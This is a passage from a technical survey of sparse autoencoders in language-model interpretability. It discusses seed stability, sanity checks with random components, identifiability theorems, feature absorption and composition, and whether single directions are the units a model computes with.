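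The scores differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between a trained and a random one-layer transformer. So random models don't always score as well, but a latent with a high score could still come from the text alone.

Seed stability distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones much better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, even though explanation scores could still be high. A latent that reappears in nearly every run is therefore better evidence of structure learned by the model than a latent with a good explanation.

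### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations, built from 3,200 known features with random directions. Each activation contained about 20 of these features, and each SAE had 3,200 latents, of which about 20 fired at a time.

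When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. (BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens.) In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

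Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. The results also suggest that stability across runs is not sufficient evidence. JumpReLU dictionaries were more reproducible than TopK dictionaries in the GPT-2 experiments, but here they recovered far fewer of the true features. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of data are very different. Still, any error that the training objective rewards, such as absorption, can appear in every run.

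Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder rows stay random, and training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.
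- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

On layer 12 of Gemma, with about 74,000 latents, the ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the frozen-decoder version 58% and the frozen-encoder version 60%.

The gaps were often smaller on tests of the latents themselves. With BatchTopK SAEs, explanations predicted when a latent would fire with 90% accuracy for the ordinary version and 88% for the soft-frozen one. In a test of how well a single latent could detect a concept, the ordinary SAE and the frozen-decoder version both reached 70% accuracy, and the frozen-encoder version reached 65%. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

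The last test measured whether swapping latents between prompts could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher numbers of active latents, and the soft-frozen version matched or exceeded this. The frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder about 0.63.

#### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The abstract of *Sanity Checks* describes the restricted SAEs as matching fully trained ones. That is mostly true of the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's starting direction and v the direction of a real feature, perpendicular to r. The latent can move to

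0.8r + 0.6v

This vector has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its cosine with v is 0.6, whereas two independent random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The latent can therefore align with v far more than chance would predict while remaining "near" its random start.

Both versions with a restricted decoder still train the encoder freely. Since the encoder determines when a latent fires, it isn't surprising that explanations can predict the firing. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of interpretability, and only about 30% of the latents in that version had explanations that were more than 70% accurate.

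The calculation also shows why comparing seeds is a useful extra test. Suppose that two runs start the latent for v from perpendicular directions r₁ and r₂. The cosine between the resulting latents is

(0.8r₁ + 0.6v) · (0.8r₂ + 0.6v) = 0.36

Both latents could fire on the right texts and have good explanations, but a threshold of 0.7 would count them as different. Something similar may happen in ordinary SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions often stay close to their starting values while the loss stops improving early. They suggest that training reduces the error through small adjustments, but they haven't confirmed this. If they are right, some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the random starting weights and is weak evidence about the model.

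They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a case against SAEs. An interpretable latent shows that the activations contain enough information to pick out a recognisable set of texts. Random models can have such latents too, so finding one doesn't show that the model learned to represent what those texts have in common. It also doesn't show that the latent's direction is the right one, that another training run would find it, or that the model uses it.

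### Making dictionaries agree

One response to these findings is to look for features that recur across several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on explanation scores and on detecting concepts with one latent, and slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information.

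This shows that researchers can make a dictionary more stable without losing much reconstruction quality, though they have to train several SAEs. But keeping the latents that most runs agree on makes a dictionary more reproducible even if those latents are not the model's own units. It may also discard rare features that only a few runs find, which would make the dictionary less complete. The further training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruct the activations.

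Another approach is to restrict what the SAE can learn. Archetypal SAEs tie each latent to examples from the training data, which limits how much SAEs trained from different seeds can differ. They were originally tested on vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight in the loss to errors along directions with little variance. This reduced the number of unstable latents but made reconstruction substantially worse.

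### Does more data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference rose steadily:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
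| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a researcher who tracked only that might stop training long before the latents had settled. Partners appeared before close matches did. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already agreed on a partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but the directions were usually still far apart.

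These figures do not measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from the shared start, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less. The GPT-2 experiments did use different seeds, and more data also helped there but left about 8% of latents unstable.

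### Similar features in different models

If features were only artifacts of the SAE, there would be little reason to expect dictionaries from different language models to be similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests for this similarity by comparing Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and a first-generation Gemma model with Gemma-2-2B.

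The models' residual streams have different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between their latents isn't defined. Lan and colleagues instead paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own on the same text. They then compared the two sets of decoder directions as wholes, using measures that ignore rotation. One of these, SVCCA, finds directions in the two spaces along which the paired latents vary together. Another tests whether latents that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other.

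For almost every pair of layers, excluding each model's first layer, the SVCCA score was higher than at least 99% of the scores from random pairings. Distance-based scores were much lower, though many still exceeded those from random pairings. Latents for a particular subject, such as emotions, formed regions that were more similar across models than the dictionaries as a whole.

Scoring higher than random pairings shows some similarity, but it doesn't show that most latents have an equivalent. Lan and colleagues also filtered the pairs before scoring them, which raised the scores considerably. They removed latents that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their most activating words. They used at most 30,000 tokens of text to pair the latents, which is too few to learn much about rare ones. They conclude that different models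 share similar subspaces, but that many individual features differ.

The two Pythia models were also trained on the same kind of text and use the same tokenizer. If even random networks preserve some of the structure of text, two trained models could have similar dictionaries partly because their input is similar. Comparing a trained model with a random one in the same way would show how much of the similarity depends on what the models learned.

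## When can a sparse dictionary recover the directions that generated the data?

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so comparing dictionaries trained on real activations can't show which latents are correct. Theorists instead assume that activations are sparse sums of m fixed directions in d dimensions, and ask when training would find those directions.

### Agreement and truth

Identifiability has two meanings in this literature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines it as agreement between training runs. A type of SAE is nearly identifiable if any two independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

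Researchers can test this definition on real models because it doesn't require knowing the true directions. Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering those directions, because two different dictionaries cannot both be correct. But it isn't sufficient, because every run can make the same error, such as absorption.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, ask instead whether the activations determine the true directions. Their definition allows changes in order and scale, and small changes in angle. A dictionary also passes if it splits a true feature among several latents, as long as some weighted sum of them points along the true direction. Only the smallest such dictionary is unique. This is weaker than the uniqueness a true basis requires.

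### Two features that often occur together

Suppose that a model stores features A and B in perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 when present. If the SAE has one latent for each, the mean number of active latents per token is

P(A only) + P(B only) + 2P(both)

Now add a spare latent that points midway between A and B and fires alone when both are present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the mean falls to

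P(A only) + P(B only) + P(both)

When features A and B occur together, a dictionary with a combined latent for "A and B" can activate that one latent instead of two separate ones. This lowers the mean number of active latents per token by P(both), the probability that A and B occur together. If each occurs on 10% of tokens, independently of the other, both occur on 1%, and the mean falls from 0.20 to 0.19. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latent even though the model stores the two features separately.

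The spare latent could instead represent a feature C that the dictionary lacks. Suppose C has strength 1 and occurs on a share q of tokens. Representing it lowers the squared error by q and raises the sparsity penalty by λq, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The combined latent lowers the penalty by λ(2 − √2)P(both), or about 0.59λP(both), so it is the better use of the spare latent when

0.59λP(both) > (1 − λ)q

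With λ = 0.1, combining A and B is worth more than adding the missing feature C when A and B occur together at least 15 times as often as C occurs. In the example, this is true of any missing feature that occurs less often than about once in 1,500 tokens. Many specialised features are much rarer than that, so the pressure to form combinations is greatest for pairs of frequent features.

The sparsity penalty falls by less if the strengths of A and B vary independently. The combined latent then usually has to be active alongside the latent for A or B, so the number of active latents doesn't fall.

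### Composed features in a toy model

A toy experiment tested whether SAEs learn such combinations. The model had two hidden dimensions and four features, which we can call red, green, circle and square. Every input had one colour and one shape. The model stored red and green at opposite ends of one line, and circle and square at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. The experimenters then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations.

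In the first version, the colour and the shape always had equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions such as "green circle". Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any of the original directions.

However, this dataset was a poor test. If the two strengths are always equal, every activation lies on a diagonal. Four diagonal features that occur one at a time would produce the same activations, so no method could tell from these data that the "true" features were colours and shapes. Critics therefore considered the SAEs successful for finding the diagonals, and the experimenters accepted that the dataset was badly designed.

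In the second version, the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly. Here the activations fill a square evenly, and they do contain information about the original axes. The coordinates along those axes are independent, while a large coordinate along one diagonal forces the other to be small, so a method that looked for independent coordinates could in principle find them.

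The sparsity penalty favours the diagonals. For an activation (s, t), with both numbers between −1 and 1, the two descriptions have these penalties, leaving out the factor λ:

original axes: |s| + |t|, which averages 1

diagonals: √2 × (the larger of |s| and |t|), which averages about 0.94

Both descriptions need only four latents, so an SAE can prefer the combinations even when it has no latents to spare.

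In a third version, 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape. By the same calculation, the average penalty is now about 0.63 for the original directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The SAEs found the original directions more often, but still not reliably, even though those directions now had the lower penalty. These failures probably came from the optimisation. An earlier proposal had suggested adding a penalty on latents with similar directions as a remedy, but this did not help in this toy model.

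### Recovery when features occur one at a time

A dictionary can have the correct directions and still give the wrong values. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs that have no bias terms and use the same directions for encoding and decoding. They assumed that the true features are independent and equally likely to be absent. They proved that using the true directions minimises the reconstruction loss for some regular arrangements of those directions, such as opposite pairs and polygons.

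In one of their examples, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The three latents then have the values

0.5, 0.2 and 0

The strongest feature appears weaker than the first one, and the third has vanished.

Cui and colleagues proved that this problem disappears as S approaches 1, if no two true directions have a positive cosine. The SAE then recovers the features, and the solution is unique if the dictionary has exactly m latents. When S is close to 1, almost every input that has any feature has only one. That feature's latent gives the correct strength, and every other latent outputs zero because its value before the ReLU is zero or negative.

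Neither condition is realistic for language. SAEs typically use dozens or hundreds of latents per token, which suggests that many features are present at once. The condition on cosines severely limits superposition, because a d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions with no positive cosines between them. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the limit is 4,608 features, less than a third of the number of latents in a small Gemma Scope dictionary. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to the dimensions that mix more features.

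#### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to SAEs with separate encoders and decoders, and to transcoders. It approximated the reconstruction loss by considering one feature at a time. An SAE's approximate loss is zero if it correctly reconstructs every true direction when that direction occurs alone. When there are more latents than features, many dictionaries meet this condition, including some with no latent along any true direction.

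For example, suppose that one true feature points along (1, 0), and that two latents always fire together:

0.625 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.625 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0)

The reconstruction is perfect even though neither latent points along the true direction, so reconstruction alone can't distinguish this solution from the correct one. A sparsity penalty would discourage it, because the two values add up to 1.25, whereas one correct latent would have the value 1.

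Training can also stop at a solution that is not the best one. Tang and colleagues describe an SAE with two perpendicular features and two latents, where only the more active latent can fire on each input. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other never fires. The total squared error is 1, and no small change to the weights reduces it, even though a perfect solution exists. This could explain some latents that never fire. It is also consistent with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which reinitialising such latents during training lowered the final loss.

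The approximation is accurate only for very sparse features. If each feature occurs with probability at most p, where p is no more than 1/m, the approximation differs from the real loss by at most

C(mp)²

where C is the largest possible loss on one input and mp is the largest possible average number of features per input. If mp is 1, the bound is C, which says nothing useful. If mp is 0.1, it falls to 1% of C. The analysis is therefore reliable when most inputs have no active features at all.

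Tang and colleagues built a less sparse benchmark, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and an average of ten active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with some latent's encoder row exceeded 0.95. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,000 latents each recovered about 84% to 85% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. On the more crowded artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. The share of features an SAE design recovers can therefore depend heavily on which artificial data it is tested on.

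Tang and colleagues also tried feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards known true directions. In the three better designs, this raised recovery of the other features by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The true directions are unknown for image embeddings, so they used the average embedding of each class instead. With 30 anchors, the share of class averages that matched a latent rose from 0% to about 24%. But similar classes have similar averages, so a latent anchored to one class may also match its neighbours.

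### Recovery with several features at once

Chen and colleagues allow more than one feature per token. Their identifiability theorem has four main conditions:

- Each token has at most s features, and s does not grow with m.
- A feature's average strength, when it is present, is not close to zero.
- The cosine between any two true directions approaches zero as m grows.
- Co-occurrence is low. For any two features i and j, the share of i's tokens that also contain j is far below 1/√m.

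Under these conditions, the activations determine the true directions, in the weaker sense that allows splitting. The theorem covers only dictionaries that meet the conditions, so it doesn't rule out another dictionary that reconstructs the activations equally well but has, for example, latents that often fire together.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a simple training method, which gives every latent the same negative bias so that each fires on a small share of tokens, finds the features. If the true feature directions are random, each one has at least one latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 within a fixed number of training steps.

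This result also requires each feature to be nearly as common as the most common one, to within a factor that grows only as a power of log m. The dictionary must be very wide too, with roughly m^1.5 latents even in the best case, or about 32 million for 100,000 features. Simulations succeeded with far fewer latents when each could respond to what the others had already reconstructed, an interaction not included in the proof.

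In another simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three features per input, the SAE recovered most features when co-occurrence was low. Recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. This result gives the threshold some support beyond the proof, at least for artificial data in which all features are similar.

Language doesn't fit these conditions well, because feature frequencies in text probably differ by many orders of magnitude and related concepts may have similar directions. As Shi and colleagues stress, such a theorem applies to a real model only if its assumptions hold there, or if someone proves that small violations have little effect on the result. A recognisable label on a latent isn't evidence that either requirement is met.

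### What the objective allows

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks what any dictionary must look like if it minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, without assuming that true features exist. The analysis is idealised because it allows any code for each activation, whereas an SAE's encoder can produce only some codes.

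For two latents, the condition compares the angle between them with when they fire. Let z₂ be the value of latent 2, and define

r = (z₂ − average of z₂) / (average of z₂)

so r is −1 when latent 2 is silent. Now look only at tokens on which latent 1 is silent. If the dictionary is optimal, the negative of the cosine between the two latents must lie between the lowest and highest values of r on those tokens. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

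If the latents are independent, then when latent 1 is inactive, latent 2 is sometimes inactive too and sometimes fires at full strength. Suppose latent 2 fires on 20% of tokens, always with strength 1. Then r ranges from −1 to 4, which covers every possible cosine, so the pair passes at any angle. The same is true of any two independent latents of constant strength that each fire on at most half of all tokens.

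Let latent 1 stand for dogs and latent 2 for labradors. The labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is, so r is always −1. The condition requires a cosine of 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have both a general dog latent and a distinct labrador latent that fires only when the dog latent does. It can instead split dogs into breeds, or keep a "dog" latent that stays inactive for labradors, as in absorption. The absence of such a pair from a dictionary is no evidence that the model lacks the hierarchy.

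Dorrell tested the condition on about 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 Small SAE, and no pair violated it on text like the training data. The same latents violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that normally fired on French loan words fired throughout French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent did. A dictionary that meets the condition suits its training data but may not contain the true features.

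The objective can also affect how many latents a dictionary uses for a single quantity. Dorrell proved that when activations lie along one line and the penalty is small, an optimal dictionary uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens. Otherwise, it uses two latents that point in opposite directions. The opposite pairs found among dense latents match this prediction for a single, frequently active quantity.

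With unlimited width, the penalty keeps favouring latents that represent combinations. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same activation, a single latent pointing directly at that activation gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. In the limit, an optimal dictionary can have a separate latent for every direction that occurs in the data. This supports Leask and colleagues' doubt that larger SAEs will produce canonical units.

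### SAEs designed to agree

Nelson and colleagues tried to design SAEs that learn the same dictionary and codes in every run. They proved that codes can differ even when the dictionary is the same, because some dictionaries allow several equally good codes for the same activation. They also proved that dictionaries and codes nearly agree across runs if reconstruction is good enough and the active latents are distinct enough.

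To define "distinct", they take all the latents that fire on either of two inputs, and require that for any code z using only those latents,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ. Suppose that two latents have cosine c. For the code (1, −1), the middle term is 2(1 − c), while ‖z‖² is 2. If c is close to 1, the middle term is close to zero, so exchanging one latent for the other barely changes the reconstruction. Different runs could then use either.

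The theorem also requires that, for every latent, two inputs can share that latent and no other. A latent that fires only together with a broader one fails this requirement, because any two inputs that share it also share the broader one. But the requirement applies to the SAE's latents, which may differ from the true features. If absorption stops the broad latent from firing whenever the narrow one fires, the codes can meet the requirement while misrepresenting the hierarchy, and different runs could then learn the same wrong dictionary.

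Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative values, so one latent can describe both directions along a line. They added a penalty that makes competing latents more distinct. Finally, they replaced the encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. The table compares runs with different seeds, on artificial data with 4,096 random directions and on Pythia-160M. "Active overlap" is the intersection over union of the latents that fire on the same input, after matching the dictionaries:

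| Design | Active overlap, artificial | Dictionary cosine, artificial | Active overlap, Pythia | Dictionary cosine, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| Distinctness penalty added | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

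The full design was almost perfectly consistent on the artificial data. However, those data put TopK at a disadvantage, because the true features had negative as well as positive strengths. A TopK SAE needs two latents for each feature of this kind, or 8,192 in total, but it had only 4,096.

On Pythia, the full design had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs. Allowing negative values without the other changes gave the most agreement. For a vision model, adding the distinctness penalty gave the highest active overlap, 0.59 compared with 0.52 for TopK, but the five-step encoder again reduced it. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full design's poor results to optimisation. The theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero, and an error of 0.148 may be too large.

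Chen and colleagues tested a practical version of their method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, giving each of several groups of latents a different target firing frequency. The method was more consistent across seeds than TopK, but less consistent than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty in three of four comparisons.

### Generic and specialised features

The recovery theorems seem to predict that SAEs will find rare, separate specialised features more easily than frequent, overlapping generic ones. The co-occurrence condition of Chen and colleagues supports part of this. Suppose a generic feature occurs on 10% of tokens, independently of every other feature. It then occurs on 10% of the tokens where any given specialised feature occurs. With a million features, the condition limits this rate to far below 0.1%, so the generic feature breaks it even though it is uncorrelated with the others. A feature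 this frequent would break the condition whenever there are more than 100 features.

But the proofs do not show that SAEs fail on generic features, because the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. The training theorem also does not compare generic features with specialised ones. If each token has at most s of the m features, the average feature frequency is at most s/m, and the theorem requires that no feature be much more common than the others. Every feature in the theorem is therefore rare when m is large.

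Many specialised features also rarely or never occur without a broader one. The word "short" always begins with S, so a feature for "short" always occurs with the feature for words beginning with S. A feature for contract law may almost always occur with one for formal English. The theorems cover a rare feature only if it seldom occurs with any other particular feature.

Other results suggest that frequency by itself helps recovery. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose features had very unequal frequencies, three of them recovered almost only the most common features. This makes sense because missing a common feature adds more to the reconstruction error than missing a rare one. Dorrell's condition also allows independent features that are active on up to half of all tokens.

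The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about overlap between features than about their frequency. A generic feature that occurs alongside many different features can have its own latent in an optimal dictionary of limited width. But if a specialised feature never occurs without a particular broad one, an optimal dictionary cannot give each its own latent and have both fire whenever their features are present. Frequency becomes a disadvantage mainly in wide dictionaries, where pairs of generic features occur together often enough to justify separate latents for the pairs.

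## Are single directions the units the model computes with?

The recovery theorems assume that every activation is a sum of fixed directions. Even if this is true and a dictionary has found all the directions, the fourth claim in "true basis" would still be open, because the next layers could compute with single directions, groups of directions, or something that isn't a direction at all.

### The strong feature hypothesis

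The linear representation hypothesis has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, many properties have their own directions. The experiments on refusal and on translation into English support this. In the strong version, everything the model represents has its own direction, and the model computes only by operating on these directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If all of this is true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole model, and researchers could search the list for dangerous features.

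The strong version could be true even if many directions have no such meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a model might hold a similar counter in one direction. But the counter would not correspond to anything in the text, so the passages that activate it might have no common theme.

A researcher named the strong feature hypothesis in 2024 in order to argue against it. He doubted that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, so it is unclear whether a model should have a feature for dogs, for breeds or for both. He also argued that a direction's meaning depends on how the model uses it. In small Pythia models, he found latents that seemed to carry the number of a noun (singular or plural) through a relative clause. The texts that activated these latents most strongly suggested a narrower meaning and would have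 been a misleading guide to their role in that circuit.

He also argues that saying a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" leaves open how the feature itself recognises Arabic. It might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar, and we can't tell which from the label. At some point the explanation has to describe a process rather than another feature.

The process may also leave no feature behind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a number in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones, where a system behaves as if it had some knowledge but no part of the system represents that knowledge. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, might choose a move because a search 200 moves deep found that it led to better outcomes. The program holds explicit estimates of how good particular positions are, but the reason for the choice is spread over the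 whole search. If language models also have tacit knowledge, some of the features that Olah counted as missing may not exist.

AlphaZero shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it doesn't show that language models rely on it. The critic himself said he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

#### Replies to the criticism

Some readers asked what evidence could falsify the hypothesis. If researchers fail to understand a direction, the model may not use it, or may use it for something people find hard to understand. The critic answered that a mechanism would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but did not operate on single directions. One reader suggested MLP blocks as an obvious example because they are nonlinear. But supporters of superposition already try to explain MLP blocks as approximate operations on feature directions,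 and treat the rest as noise. Supporters could also save the hypothesis by broadening the definition of a feature, but that would make it harder to test.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect single directions. When a model makes a yes-or-no decision with a linear threshold, the decision depends only on the activation's component along one direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary. This argument is convincing for such decisions, but it doesn't apply to quantities that a model combines without making a yes-or-no decision.

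In a later review of his own essay, the critic wrote that he had been too cautious and should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. He thought the argument about explanation had probably always been enough to refute versions in which every direction has a human meaning. He found the claim that directions are the model's main internal format, whatever they mean, more defensible, but he was sceptical of that too. He still thought SAEs were useful for exploration.

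His argument about explanation is a strong objection to treating a label as a full account of how a model recognises something, but a weaker objection to the claim that models compute with directions. Later layers could use a direction for Arabic as a variable even if computing its value is complicated.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Part of this disagreement comes from using the word "feature" in different ways:

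- **A primitive of the computation.** The feature is a variable in the algorithm that the network runs.
- **A property that researchers can find and change.** The model represents the property, and changing the representation alters the output in a sensible way. Most work with SAEs uses this meaning in practice.
- **An assumption of a theory.** The theorist supplies the features and studies how a network could store them.

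Only the first meaning makes features the model's own units, and it is hard to establish even in tiny networks. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the kind of addition used for hours on a clock. It represented its inputs as sines and cosines, and its MLP block had to combine them. After checking every possible input, the researchers concluded that the block multiplied pairs of these numbers. One of them later suggested that it did so using the identity

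xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with straight-line segments approximating the squares. Later work found that the block was instead approximating an integral of trigonometric functions. All of these accounts fit what the block outputs reasonably well, but they disagree about the steps it takes.

### Eggs and cubes

Suppose a network has to identify red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes. At one layer, its activation is

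x = (colour)·u + (shape)·v

where colour is 1 for red and −1 for blue, shape is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube, and u and v are perpendicular directions. In a sample of 20 images, there are three ways to describe this layer:

| Description | Entries in the list | Entries used per image |
|---|---|---|
| Properties: colour and shape | 2 | 2 |
| Object types, such as "red egg" | 4 | 1 |
| Individual images | 20 | 1 |

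All three descriptions predict what the network does on these images. If the next layer uses colour and shape separately, the first also describes the network's algorithm.

An SAE might still learn the object types, because they use fewer entries per image and can capture extra information. If blue eggs are often furry and blue cubes are slightly translucent, and the network represents this too, the four types no longer lie in one plane. A description using the four types can then keep information that is lost when only colour and shape are used.

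The three descriptions range from memorised cases, through groups of similar cases, to the primitives of the algorithm. The interpretability researcher who proposed this example argued that describing groups of similar cases is useful even if the network doesn't compute with those groups. Software testers similarly divide a program's possible inputs into groups that it should treat alike and test a few from each. If researchers can show that a network treats all blue eggs alike, they don't need to test every one. One entry per case may even be the right description of facts that models have to memorise, such as celebrities' birthdays.

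Case analysis can fail to predict what a network does in new situations. If the sample contained no red eggs, a list of the other three object types would not predict how the network handles one, but a description in terms of colour and shape would. In another thought experiment, a network receives a request for an animal, converts it into 50 numbers for properties such as size and tail length, and draws the animal from those numbers. An SAE trained on the numbers might learn "giraffe" and, if it were wider, "fat giraffe". If someone set the numbers to a unicorn's values, the network would draw a unicorn even if it had never seen one, which a dictionary of known animals would not predict.

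A defender of SAEs replied that language models perform very many tasks, but only a few at a time. A dictionary of limited size may not have room for a thousand animals as well as the cases of every other task, so it may use the 50 shared properties instead. This reply is reasonable for small dictionaries, but it becomes weaker as the dictionary grows and has room for the thousand animals too.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

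The examples so far have one correct answer about what the network uses, but a model could use both the broad properties and the narrow cases. For example, a language model might have features for a thousand animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, with directions in the same space for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits might read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots, while others might read the attribute directions, perhaps to connect any furry animal with allergies. The size direction also applies to houses and economies, so it is a generic feature, while "elephant" is a specialised one.

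A version with two dimensions shows why one dictionary can't describe both kinds of circuit well. Let the directions be

size: s = (1, 0)

furriness: f = (0, 1)

elephant: e = (0.8, −0.6)

so an elephant is large and not furry. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is e. The elephant circuit reads e·e = 1, and the size circuit reads e·s = 0.8. There are two correct ways to write the activation:

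e = 1·e

e = 0.8·s − 0.6·f

Using both at full strength would give 2e. Using both at half strength gives the right total:

e = 0.5·e + 0.4·s − 0.3·f

But now the elephant circuit appears to receive 0.5 from the elephant entry, 0.32 from size and 0.18 from furriness, although it reads only one direction. Shortening the directions instead of reducing the coefficients would not change this split.

In the full example, each circuit reads a single direction, but a dictionary of attributes makes each animal circuit seem to depend on up to 50 features. A dictionary of animals gives the size circuit a small connection to each of a thousand animal features. A dictionary with both attributes and animals makes every circuit look complicated.

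The linear representation hypothesis often combines separate claims. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the claim that activations store features linearly from the claim that linear functions can read them. In the animal example, linear functions can read all 1,050 features, with some interference, but that doesn't provide a single list of parts that makes every circuit simple.

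#### Is "elephant" a real feature here?

One objection is that the attributes are the only real features, and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. The model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes, so an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes would have the same activation. On this view, a real elephant feature would need its own direction that stays the same when the animal is tiny, pink or furry.

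The researcher who proposed the example replied that the coordinates of the activation are "base units" in the same sense, because every direction is a combination of them. That doesn't make them a good way to understand the model. The model could also represent a tiny elephant by adding the tiny and elephant directions, with interference of about 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 between them. He suggested a version with 50 extra dimensions in which each animal has a random label as well as its attributes. He expected the same problem there but said he had not checked carefully.

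The two sides use different tests. The objection relies on whether a property can vary independently, which favours the attributes, while the reply relies on which directions the circuits read, which include both attributes and animals. The second test is closer to what "the model computes in these units" means. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows that one dictionary can be inadequate, but not that this often happens in language models.

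### Features that need several directions

Some features may not fit on a line at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several coordinates breaks down into simpler ones. They look at the values the feature takes on the text where it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, in one of these ways:

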